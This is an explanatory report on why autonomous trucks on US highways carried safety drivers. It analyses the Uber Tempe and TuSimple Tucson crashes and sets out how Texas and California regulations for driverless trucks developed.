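# Safety drivers in autonomous trucks on US highways: why they stayed aboard, and what changed in Texas and California

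## What the person in the cab was there to do

An autonomous truck has an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, that does all of the driving within set conditions. The system steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road, plans lane changes and works the lights. People still choose the destination and departure time. Most of the autonomous trucks tested on US highways are Class 8 tractors, the heaviest class, which can weigh 80,000 pounds with a loaded trailer. For years these trucks ran with a safety driver, a licensed person in the driver's seat who watched the road and the system and had to take over at once if there was a problem with either.

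California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules the state adopted in April 2026, defines an "autonomous vehicle test driver" as someone who sits in the driver's seat, holds the proper class of license, monitors the surroundings, supervises the system and can take physical control immediately. Someone in the cab who doesn't meet all of these conditions isn't a test driver under the rules, whatever the company calls them. Test drivers are also expected to know the limits of the technology and be able to drive safely in every condition the test might involve. Their training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Test drivers on heavy trucks must also follow the same hours-of-service limits as ordinary truckers.

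### Who has to respond when something fails

The usual terms for automated driving come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts the technology into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on any road a person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for trucks, and they differ mainly in who has to respond when something goes wrong.

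At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and catch whatever the system misses, without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under the conditions it was designed for. The person may stop watching but must stay ready to respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the system handles its own failures. *Levels of Automation*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

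Who handles a fault depends on the level of automation. Suppose a faulty brake caliper makes the vehicle pull left whenever it slows. In SAE's Level 2 example, the driver notices the drift and either corrects it or switches the feature off. In the Level 4 example, the system detects the drift, corrects it and continues in a reduced "limp-home" mode until it can stop safely. In the standard's closest Level 3 example, a tire bursts, and the person feels the vehicle handling badly, takes the wheel, turns on the hazard lights and pulls onto the shoulder.

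Three more terms from the standard come up constantly in arguments about trucks.

- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions the system's designers built it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and hours. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, by day, on prescribed roads. A detour or a delay past sunset would take that truck outside its domain with nothing broken.
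- The **fallback** is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over or the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop.
- The **minimal risk condition** is the stable, stopped state at the end of a trip that cannot or should not go on. It can mean stopping in the current lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot. These are very different outcomes on an interstate, where a tractor-trailer standing in a live lane is a hazard itself.

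A Level 4 fallback works only if enough of the system survives the fault. SAE's examples include a backup power supply and a second computing module that takes over if the first fails. If a failure disables the whole system, a simple vehicle function may still stop the truck wherever it is, but the standard does not count that as fallback. In a truck without backup brakes and steering, the safety driver served as the backup.

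The levels describe what the designers intend, which causes much confusion. SAE International says it is incorrect to label a Level 4 prototype "Level 2" just because a test driver is supervising it. A "Level 4 truck" may therefore be a finished product that needs no supervision or a prototype that someone must watch constantly. During testing, the safety driver is there because the truck has not yet been shown to do everything its designers intend.

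Both states use this vocabulary. California's definition of an automated driving system covers Levels 3 to 5. Texas defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or 5, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. To run one commercially without a human driver in Texas, a company must now attest that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails.

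### Drivers, observers and people elsewhere

News reports often use "operator" or "monitor" for people with quite different responsibilities. The table separates five roles.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | Must the person be ready to drive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | Watches the road and supervises the system | Yes, immediately |
| Observer | In the cab, sometimes in the driver's seat | Watches the trip but, by the company's account, has no responsibility for driving or supervising | No |
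| Passenger | In the vehicle | Rides along | No |
| Remote assistant | Usually an operations center | Advises the system, gives it a new task or tells it to stop | No, and does not steer or brake |
| Remote driver | Usually an operations center | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Yes, when assigned |

The observer is the hardest of these roles to classify. Under SAE's definitions, a person in the driver's seat is a passenger while a Level 4 feature is engaged, because that person has no role in operating the vehicle. California's definition of a passenger excludes anyone who monitors the vehicle. An observer who watches how the truck behaves but isn't expected to take over therefore seems to fit neither California's "passenger" nor its "test driver". SAE's standard for finished systems also has no separate role for a person supervising a Level 4 prototype. A companion document,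 SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), includes that role under the name "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

Where a person sits doesn't reliably show what they are responsible for, but it does affect what they could do in an emergency, because an observer behind the wheel can reach the controls. Whether using them would work depends on the truck, since SAE's standard allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control, or to prevent a human from taking over at all, where a sudden handover would raise the risk of a crash.

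Remote assistants and remote drivers differ in a similar way. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed, but the system still does the driving. A remote driver would steer the vehicle around or over the bag. California treats remote driving as much closer to ordinary driving than remote assistance. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's license, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Neither is a close substitute for a safety driver. An assistant typically steps in once the system has met something it cannot manage, so is no help if the system has failed to notice a stopped car.

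The word "driverless" adds to the confusion because it can describe a truck with someone in the cab. SAE's definition allows people aboard as long as none of them is driving or standing by to take over. Companies and reporters have often used the word for trips with a person in the cab. The developer Aurora kept using it in Texas after putting an observer back in the driver's seat. This usage is consistent with SAE's definition, but readers may wrongly picture an empty cab.

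### What the job included

A safety driver did several jobs, and a company that wants to run trucks with nobody in the cab has to find another way to do each of them.

Catching software errors is the job people usually think of. Even when the hardware works and the system reports no fault, the software may overlook an obstacle, misread another driver's movement or plan a bad path. There may be no alarm, because the system often can't detect these errors. A person who waits for an alert, as at Level 3, would be too late. This is why California's definition requires continuous monitoring, even for a truck designed to need none.

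Better software does not solve the problem of failed hardware. If the electronics that normally work the brakes or turn the wheels stop responding, the computer can be left with no way to carry out a stop it has planned, but a person in the seat may still be able to use the pedal and steering wheel. Replacing that person requires redundancy, meaning second sets of critical parts. The software developer usually cannot build these in alone, so the truck's manufacturer has a say in when the driver leaves.

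Besides steering, truck drivers inspect the vehicle before a trip, stop at inspection stations, answer police officers, set out warning signals behind a broken-down truck and check that the load is still secure. SAE's standard assigns some of this work to "fleet operations", including checking that a vehicle is ready for the road, managing emergencies and acting as the responsible party in dealings with police and other authorities.

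Under California's rules, part of the job can move out of the cab. When no driver is aboard, a remote assistant or remote driver must obey officers during an inspection or traffic stop, and must not let the truck move until an officer directs it. They must also follow directions from first responders and traffic crews when a closure forces a truck off its planned route. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reported that the trucks still have to pull in at patrol stations. Remote staff can talk to an officer, but putting a warning triangle on the road or tightening a strap takes a person at the truck, or a device that makes that person unnecessary.

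These jobs may become unnecessary at different times. A company might trust its software on a given route but lack backup steering, or have both but have nobody to deal with a shifted load.

### Why a truck leaves less room for error

Robotaxi companies face most of the same problems with cars, but a loaded truck makes them harder, mainly because of its weight. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Truck Smart Driver Education Lesson Plan* (2017) compares a 4,000-pound car with an 80,000-pound tractor-trailer, both traveling at 65 mph in ideal conditions.

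| | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 71 feet | 245 feet | 316 feet |
| Loaded tractor-trailer | 71 feet | 454 feet | 525 feet |

From 65 mph, the truck needs 454 feet to brake to a stop, 209 feet more than the car. If the two are traveling side by side, their drivers brake at the same moment and each vehicle slows at a steady rate, the car stops after 245 feet. The truck passes that point at 65 × √(1 − 245/454), or about 44 mph. If there is an obstacle just beyond it, the car stops in time, but the truck, with 20 times the car's mass, hits the obstacle at about 44 mph.

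Utah's truck figure may be too high for newer vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, a 2009 rule, requires most new tractors to stop within 250 feet from 60 mph when fully loaded. Testers disconnect the trailer's brakes for this test, but Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that a complete 80,000-pound rig should meet the limit too. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 250 feet at 60 mph becomes about 293 feet at 65. Adding the same 71 feet of reaction distance gives 364 feet, compared with Utah's 525. This isn't directly comparable with Utah's 316 feet for the car, because the car figure assumes fairly gentle braking, about 0.6 g, and many modern cars can stop shorter. Trucks still need more distance to stop than cars, but the difference is probably smaller than the manual suggests.

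Swerving is also a weaker option in a truck. UDOT notes that a truck's high center of gravity makes it easier to tip over, so a sharp turn that would avoid a crash in a car can roll a tractor-trailer.

For a safety driver, the main concern is reaction distance. At 65 mph a truck covers about 95 feet every second, so Utah's 71 feet allows roughly three-quarters of a second to act on a danger the driver has already recognized. Someone supervising a computer must first judge whether the system is about to deal with the danger or has missed it. If that took two seconds, the truck would travel about 190 feet, nearly the difference between the car and the truck in Utah's table. A safety driver must also stay attentive to be useful, which is hard on a long, uneventful highway run.

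### The puzzle in Texas and California

Texas has not required a human in the cab of an automated truck since 2017, yet companies testing there kept paying people to sit in the driver's seat for years afterward. California had detailed rules for test drivers in cars, but it excluded vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more from its testing program, even with a driver at the wheel. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) first announced that manufacturers could apply to test heavy trucks on April 28, 2026.

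## Early trials and two crashes with a safety driver aboard

Three developers ran trucks on public highways with the driver's seat empty years before any company ran a regular driverless service. Each run needed preparation that a freight company could not repeat every day.

Otto, a startup that Uber owned by then, ran the first of these trials. On October 20, 2016, its truck carried 51,744 cans of Budweiser more than 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado, from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs (Anheuser-Busch, 2016). A driver merged onto the interstate and switched the system on at about 12:30 a.m., according to KQED's *Beer Run Self-Driving Truck Goes 120-Plus Miles on Colorado Delivery*. The driver, whom Heavy Duty Trucking named as Walter Martin, then monitored the trip from the sleeper berth. AutoTrader.ca's *Otto and Budweiser Make First Self-Driving Beer Delivery* (2016) reported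 that Otto had mapped the road carefully, chosen an hour with little traffic and arranged a police escort. Martin couldn't have taken the wheel at once from a bunk behind the seats, so he doesn't fit the definition of a safety driver.

On June 16, 2019, Starsky Robotics ran a truck with no one in the cab for 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike. The truck pulled an unloaded trailer in light traffic, with escort vehicles ahead and behind. According to CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* (2019), a remote driver 200 miles away steered it out of a rest area and handed over to the onboard system at about 30 mph. He later triggered a lane change, monitored the truck at 55 mph and slowed it for the exit. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida* reports that, by the company's count, he handled only about 0.2 miles of the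 trip. In the two months before the run, Starsky's team had driven the route extensively with a safety driver aboard.

TuSimple, a San Diego developer, made a much longer run with an empty cab on December 22, 2021. The truck drove itself more than 80 miles at night on surface streets and highways, from a rail yard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution center in the Phoenix area, according to TuSimple (2021). A lead vehicle drove about five miles ahead to look for obstacles, and a crew in a second vehicle followed about half a mile behind, ready to intervene. Several unmarked police vehicles also accompanied the truck, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test*. At 65 mph, a truck takes about 28 seconds to cover half a mile, so the crew behind was too far back to do a safety driver's job by eye.

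TuSimple had set a goal of 500 practice runs before this empty-cab run but had completed fewer than half, according to people cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). The company said it had addressed "any and all legitimate concerns" before the run. It then logged hundreds more miles with empty cabs. It also kept testing trucks with people aboard, and one of those trucks crashed less than four months after the run.

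### Tempe, March 2018

The best-documented failure of a safety driver happened in a car, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber was testing. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software and the operator were each doing. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

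| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown"; predicts either no movement or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
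| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first static, then traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency recognized, braking withheld | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

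The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software had trouble predicting where she would go. Each time it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of that object's earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

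Uber's approach to emergency braking used up most of the remaining time. Because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, its software delayed braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take more than 0.71 g of deceleration. During that second the software rechecked the hazard, and Uber expected the operator to take over, but the system gave no alert until the second had passed. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash entirely.

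The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

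Without those layers, the outcome depended on the operator. Records from her phone account show that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap along the same stretch of road.

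The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact, and from there a driver watching the road should have seen the woman. The board calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That estimate seems cautious, because a car going 44 mph needs only about 70 feet to stop when braking at 0.92 g, the rate police measured at the site. That leaves 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to react.

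The driver of a loaded truck would have had far less time to react. Scaling Utah's braking figure down to 44 mph gives a braking distance of about 208 feet, and scaling the federal brake standard gives about 134 feet. From the same 243 feet, the driver would have had between half a second and 1.7 seconds to begin braking. Even a fully attentive operator could fail to start braking within half a second.

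Uber had made the job harder a few months earlier. Until the fall of 2017, each test car carried a driver who watched the road and a colleague who took notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both tasks to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. NTSB found that the change added to the operator's workload and left no second person to help watch the road. Having a colleague in the car would also have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

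### Automation complacency

The NTSB attributed the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. It also found that Uber had done too little to guard against this complacency.

Researchers have seen the effect in many settings. Among the studies NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found it in simulated industrial monitoring, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found it in air traffic control. A review by Davies and Parasuraman (1982) is the most relevant to test drivers. It found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. If that holds on the road, each software improvement makes the safety driver's remaining task harder. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

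Her case is an imperfect example of complacency, though. She had put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull shift. She broke a clear rule, but Uber's records suggest that the problem went beyond her. The company checked video infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation, but it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained nine. The operator in the crash had received no reprimand, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

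Visual Expert, a human-factors site, objects that the NTSB's finding left out the driving system, which identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited another second to sound an alert. The board's statement of probable cause does name the inattentive operator first, followed by Uber's risk assessment, oversight and safety culture, but the board criticized the braking design elsewhere in its findings. Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately, and that choice seems to deserve at least as much weight as the operator's failure to look up.

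The Tempe data also allow a rough estimate of takeover time, the time a person needs to resume control. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She had no useful warning of the crash itself. She looked up about one second before impact, began to steer almost a second later, and braked 0.7 seconds after hitting the woman, about 1.7 seconds after looking up.

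Both responses came from one person, and the time of her last glance is approximate. On a highway at 65 mph, a truck would travel 286 feet during a three-second delay and about 160 feet during a 1.7-second delay before its brakes began to work.

Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. This position reduces the time it takes to reach the controls, but not the time it takes to judge whether the software has missed the hazard.

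### Tucson, April 2022

In TuSimple's crash, by contrast, the system failed as the crew was trying to switch it back on. At about 4 p.m. on April 6, 2022, one of the company's trucks was traveling at 65 mph on a dry stretch of Interstate 10 in Tucson, with a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. The system had disengaged a few minutes earlier.

Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022) describes a video in which the driver reaches over to activate the self-driving system and the truck immediately jerks left. The truck crossed a traffic lane and the shoulder and hit the concrete barrier. The crash injured nobody, but the truck narrowly missed a pickup, according to DeMattia's *TuSimple’s Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny* (2022).

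The truck turned because it carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which the system should have erased. According to an internal TuSimple report that The Wall Street Journal saw, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it. At a steady 65 mph, a truck travels 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so the command was meant for a place far behind it.

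TuSimple's report to NHTSA said the safety driver took control of the steering, but not before the left front tire and quarter panel touched the barrier. It gave no reaction time. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his blog post *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) that the driver reacted "as quickly as one could realistically hope". Simple geometry supports his view. A truck pointed 10 degrees off its lane at 65 mph moves sideways at about 17 feet per second, enough to cross a 12-foot lane in roughly 0.7 seconds. The truck's real angle may have been smaller or larger, but a person would have had very little time to recognize the turn and counter it.

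The dispute afterward was over whether the crew or the driving system was at fault. TuSimple told NHTSA that the system had not been operating at any point in the 30 seconds before contact. It said the crew had tried and failed to engage a system that was not ready, "as a result of human error". It also argued that the event fell outside the federal crash-reporting rule. Yet in the same narrative TuSimple acknowledged that the uninitialized control unit had turned the steering to the left, so a computer steered the truck toward the barrier even if the system was never "engaged".

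Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told The Wall Street Journal that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly. The truck should ignore commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old, since a truck at 65 mph moves about two feet in that time. The software should also never allow such a sharp turn at that speed, whatever command it receives. Any one of these limits might have prevented the crash, even if the crew didn't follow its procedure perfectly.

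TuSimple's response to the crash supports the researchers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) reported that the company grounded its fleet and added automated checks that stop anyone from engaging the system unless it is fully functional. If software can prevent the mistake now, it could have done so before the crash. TuSimple later accepted that its computer system and the driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

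TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, had closed its investigation without penalties. NHTSA did not open its own investigation. Neither outcome establishes how much the design was to blame.

People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained about a mechanism that didn't always let them shut the system off by turning the steering wheel, and that managers had dismissed the complaints. TuSimple responded that it sought out and reviewed employees' concerns. It is unknown whether the alleged fault played any part in the April 6 crash. If the complaints were accurate, even an alert driver who reacted correctly could have been unable to take control by steering.

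### Keeping the person useful

When Uber resumed public road testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other handled the tablet and acted as a second lookout. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The important change was this timely notice of lapses, because Uber had also filmed its operators before the crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

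Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a required break after two. Previously, they could drive for up to 10 hours, with a break required after four and a half. Operators now had to sign a separate phone policy and complete at least 30 hours of training. Uber removed the one-second braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and confined its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

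The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the oversight failures. Some of these measures would be harder to apply to long-haul trucks. A four-hour limit at 65 mph means changing drivers after no more than 260 miles, and a 25 mph speed cap would rule out highway testing. A camera can monitor a driver as closely in a truck as in a car, but at highway speed a truck travels hundreds of feet during "several seconds" of looking away. The camera also tracks only where the driver is looking, and a tired driver can stare at the road without taking much in.

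TuSimple (2020) stated in a safety presentation that a test driver and a test engineer were always on the truck. The crew near Tucson still engaged a system that wasn't ready. Koopman asked in his post whether the company had a two-person checklist for engagement and, if so, why the crew had not followed it. He argued that people never follow procedures 100% of the time, so a developer should not rely on procedure alone to prevent such a dangerous failure. A second person helps most with lapses of attention, and less when both people have the same mistaken belief about the state of the system.

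There were few outside standards for safety drivers' work. SAE International first issued J3018, its guidelines for supervised road tests, in March 2015. The guidelines covered how to train and oversee operators, choose routes, move gradually to more complex roads and disengage the system, but set no performance criteria or test procedures. Pennsylvania went further in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash. Its voluntary permit required developers testing above 25 mph to put a second operator in the front of the vehicle or give a lone driver enhanced training. All six developers testing in the state applied for the permit, and in 2019 all of them used two operators.

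Arizona, where both crashes happened, still had no special requirements for tests with an operator aboard when the NTSB published its report in late 2019. The board urged the state to require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. California's regulations, by contrast, set qualifications for test drivers.

### How much a safety driver can catch

Safety drivers do intervene. The Tempe operator responded within seconds when the system announced that it was disengaging, and the TuSimple driver's countersteering may well have kept a scrape from becoming a worse crash. Safety drivers can also respond when other road users behave badly. In FreightWaves' *‘That guy was nuts!’*, a reporter riding in a TuSimple truck watched safety driver Randy Redstone brake hard as an SUV sped past on the right during a turn. Redstone thought the system would have stopped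 by itself.

As his remark suggests, the benefit of safety drivers is hard to count. An intervention shows that the driver was unwilling to wait, but not that the system would have failed. Interventions also carry risks. NTSB's review of Uber's earlier incidents includes one in which an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

The case against relying on the driver is strongest when failures are rare. To use invented numbers, suppose an early system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses 5% of them, leaving one uncaught error every 20,000 miles. A better system makes one every 100,000 miles, but its driver, less attentive after months without trouble, misses half, leaving one uncaught error every 200,000 miles. The truck is 10 times safer overall, even though its driver is much worse at catching errors.

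Even a complacent safety driver is therefore useful. In this example, removing the driver from the better truck would double the rate of uncaught errors. But the driver's record becomes a poor guide to whether the truck is ready. Someone covering 500 miles a day would meet a dangerous error about once in 200 working days, and a long stretch without one would be weak evidence of how they would respond to the next. TuSimple maintained that the Tucson crash was the first road incident it was responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing, and a test driver could work a whole career without seeing a failure that rare.

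Some failures also happen too fast for an attentive driver to prevent. In Tempe, the operator had time to act but was not watching, a problem that better cameras and shorter shifts address. Near Tucson, the driver was paying attention and still could not keep the truck off the barrier. Preventing a sudden turn at 65 mph requires a limit, built into the truck, on the steering the software can command.

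As of 2022, TuSimple's competitors Aurora and Embark had not run trucks with empty cabs on public highways because their technology did not yet meet their own safety standards. Don Burnette, the chief executive of Kodiak Robotics, another competitor, told The Wall Street Journal that his company would keep safety drivers until he could confirm that its trucks operated more safely than an attentive human driver.

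## How Texas law came to allow trucks without a driver

Senate Bill 2205, which took effect in September 2017, let automated vehicles use Texas highways "with or without a human operator", according to *Current Texas laws*, a summary by the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT).

### The 2017 law

The law set five conditions. The vehicle had to be able to obey traffic laws, and it had to have a recording device installed by its manufacturer or the maker of the driving system. The driving system had to comply with federal law and safety standards. The owner had to register and title the vehicle in Texas and insure it as state law required. *S.B. No. 2807*, the Texas Legislature's 2025 act amending the law, reprints most of the original wording.

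Texas required no test or application for automated vehicles. Owners could tell the state that a vehicle was automated, but they didn't have to, so the state had no reliable count until 2026.

The law treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator, whether or not the owner was aboard, but only for judging compliance with traffic law. If a developer's system was driving a freight company's truck too fast, the developer was responsible. The law also treated the system as licensed, and no licensed human had to operate the vehicle while the system was engaged. Cities and state agencies were barred from regulating automated vehicles, so neither Dallas nor the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) could have ordered a company to keep a safety driver.

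The law defined an "automated driving system" as one that could do all of the driving, and respond to its own failures, without human supervision. A prototype that still needed a safety driver arguably did not meet that definition, so relying on the exemption would have been legally risky for its developer. But the law did not require any agency to check, so in practice each company decided when its truck was good enough to drive unsupervised.

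The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3026* (2021) exempts a vehicle designed for an automated system to drive on every trip from state equipment rules that exist only for human drivers. Such a vehicle also passes inspection automatically for that equipment. The House first approved the bill by 123 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 0. The exemption probably did little for the trucks then in testing, because people still drove them part of the time. It would matter more for a truck built without a steering wheel or pedals, though federal standards would still apply.

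### Bills that would have required a human

The legislature also considered bills to require a person in the vehicle. *S.B. No. 2156* (Eckhardt, 2023) would have required a licensed human operator in every automated vehicle whenever the system was engaged, and would have repealed the 2021 equipment exemption. *H.B. No. 4402* (Gámez, 2025) proposed a narrower requirement that covered commercial motor vehicles, as the state's commercial-license law defines them, but not smaller vehicles such as robotaxis.

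Neither bill would necessarily have put a safety driver in the cab. Both defined a human operator as someone in the vehicle "capable of performing" the whole driving task. The operator needed the right license, but neither bill stated a duty to watch the road or sit in the driver's seat. Otto's driver, who monitored the 2016 beer delivery from the sleeper berth, would apparently have met the requirement.

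The two bills contain no stated reasons. The obvious argument for them is that a person aboard might catch an error the software does not report, and the state would not have to judge the software itself. The Tempe crash is a good argument against relying on a person's presence alone, since the operator was in the driver's seat but looking elsewhere. Requiring a person aboard would also preserve the labor cost that driverless trucking is supposed to remove.

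Neither bill became law. Eckhardt's left no trace in the statute, and Gámez's never got past its introduced version.

*H.B. No. 3837* (Canales, 2025) would have kept the rule that no human was needed, but created a commission to issue permits and decide what applicants must show to get one. The commission could presumably have asked for test mileage or a safety case. Four of its 11 voting members would have come from companies that make or operate autonomous vehicles, two of them from the heavy-vehicle side. Permit holders would have had to report any collision within 48 hours, and the commission would have held a public hearing after a fatal one. The permit requirement would also have covered tests with safety drivers, because it applied whether or not a human was driving. The legislature instead passed a law that created no commission and required no crash reports to the state's licensing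 agency.

### The 2025 authorization law

The original stated purpose of Senate Bill 2807, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), was to let trucking companies require safety equipment without turning their independent contractors into employees. The Senate passed that version 30 to 1 on April 30, 2025. The House then added the automated vehicle rules in an amendment on third reading, the last stage before its final vote. These rules closely matched those in a separate bill, SB 2425.

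The House passed the combined bill 96 to 42 on May 28, and the Senate accepted the changes two days later, again by 30 to 1. Even the analysis of the final act calls it "narrow, targeted legislation" about contractors, and its statement of purpose gives no reason for the automated vehicle rules.

The act took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's final rules took effect. The rules took effect on February 27, 2026, so the requirements became enforceable on May 28. Until then, companies could still haul freight in Texas with no one in the cab and without state authorization.

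Anyone who uses an automated vehicle to carry goods or passengers commercially "without a human driver" now needs authorization from TxDMV. The applicant, or the manufacturer of the vehicle or driving system, must state that each vehicle:

1. can operate in compliance with Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws;
2. has the required recording device;
3. has a driving system that complies with federal law, including federal safety standards;
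4. can reach a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves the system unable to drive;
5. has Texas registration and title; and
6. has at least the insurance or self-insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

Only the statement about a minimal risk condition adds to the 2017 conditions, and the old definition of a driving system already required the system to handle its own fallback. The act doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop, so a truck that can only stop in an interstate traffic lane may still satisfy the new condition.

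The applicant must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has a plan for emergency responders. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, how to tell whether the system is engaged, and how to move and tow the vehicle safely. This covers part of a driver's role at a crash scene, where a firefighter could ask a driver in the cab to shut the truck down.

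TxDMV must approve any complete application. Authorization is free, and TxDMV does not set an expiry date. Operating without it, or without a responder plan, is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. Under the act, however, these violations do not count toward the pattern of traffic violations for which a trucking company can lose its state registration.

The act also made the driving system the legal operator while it is engaged. Police now issue any ticket for a traffic violation to the authorization holder, or to the vehicle's owner if there is no authorization.

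### What Texas does not ask for

The Texas application asks for the company's details and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. The rest consists of the company's own statements. A company can get authorization without logging a minimum number of test miles, first running its trucks with a safety driver, or submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California's permits, by contrast, now begin with a safety driver stage.

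Several commenters wanted TxDMV to require more of companies, and the department replied to each of them in *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). Dallas asked for crash histories and proof that companies had worked with local communities, but TxDMV said the act did not allow it to require either. Austin wanted companies to report the removal of human controls and major changes to a vehicle's operational design domain or speed. TxDMV said it could require this only if the change affected one of the six statements or the responder plan. A company could therefore move from dry daytime driving to rain at night without necessarily telling the state.

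One commenter thought autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driving test. A short test would be a weak safeguard on its own because it would reveal little about rare errors. Still, it is odd that Texas tests human truck drivers before licensing them but accepts a company's statement that its driving system can obey the law.

The truck developers Torc and Stack and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association supported the rules. May Mobility, a passenger-vehicle developer, wanted TxDMV to declare itself the main regulator so that other agencies would not add overlapping requirements. The governor's office was also concerned about the burden on companies. In a review approving the rules, Gunnels (2025), in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, noted that application requirements can keep companies out of the market, and that TxDMV had tried not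 to ask for unnecessary information.

These are reasonable arguments for a simple process and a single statewide regulator, but they don't justify barring that regulator from asking for a crash history, which a company could easily provide. Public opinion seems to favor somewhat tighter rules. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

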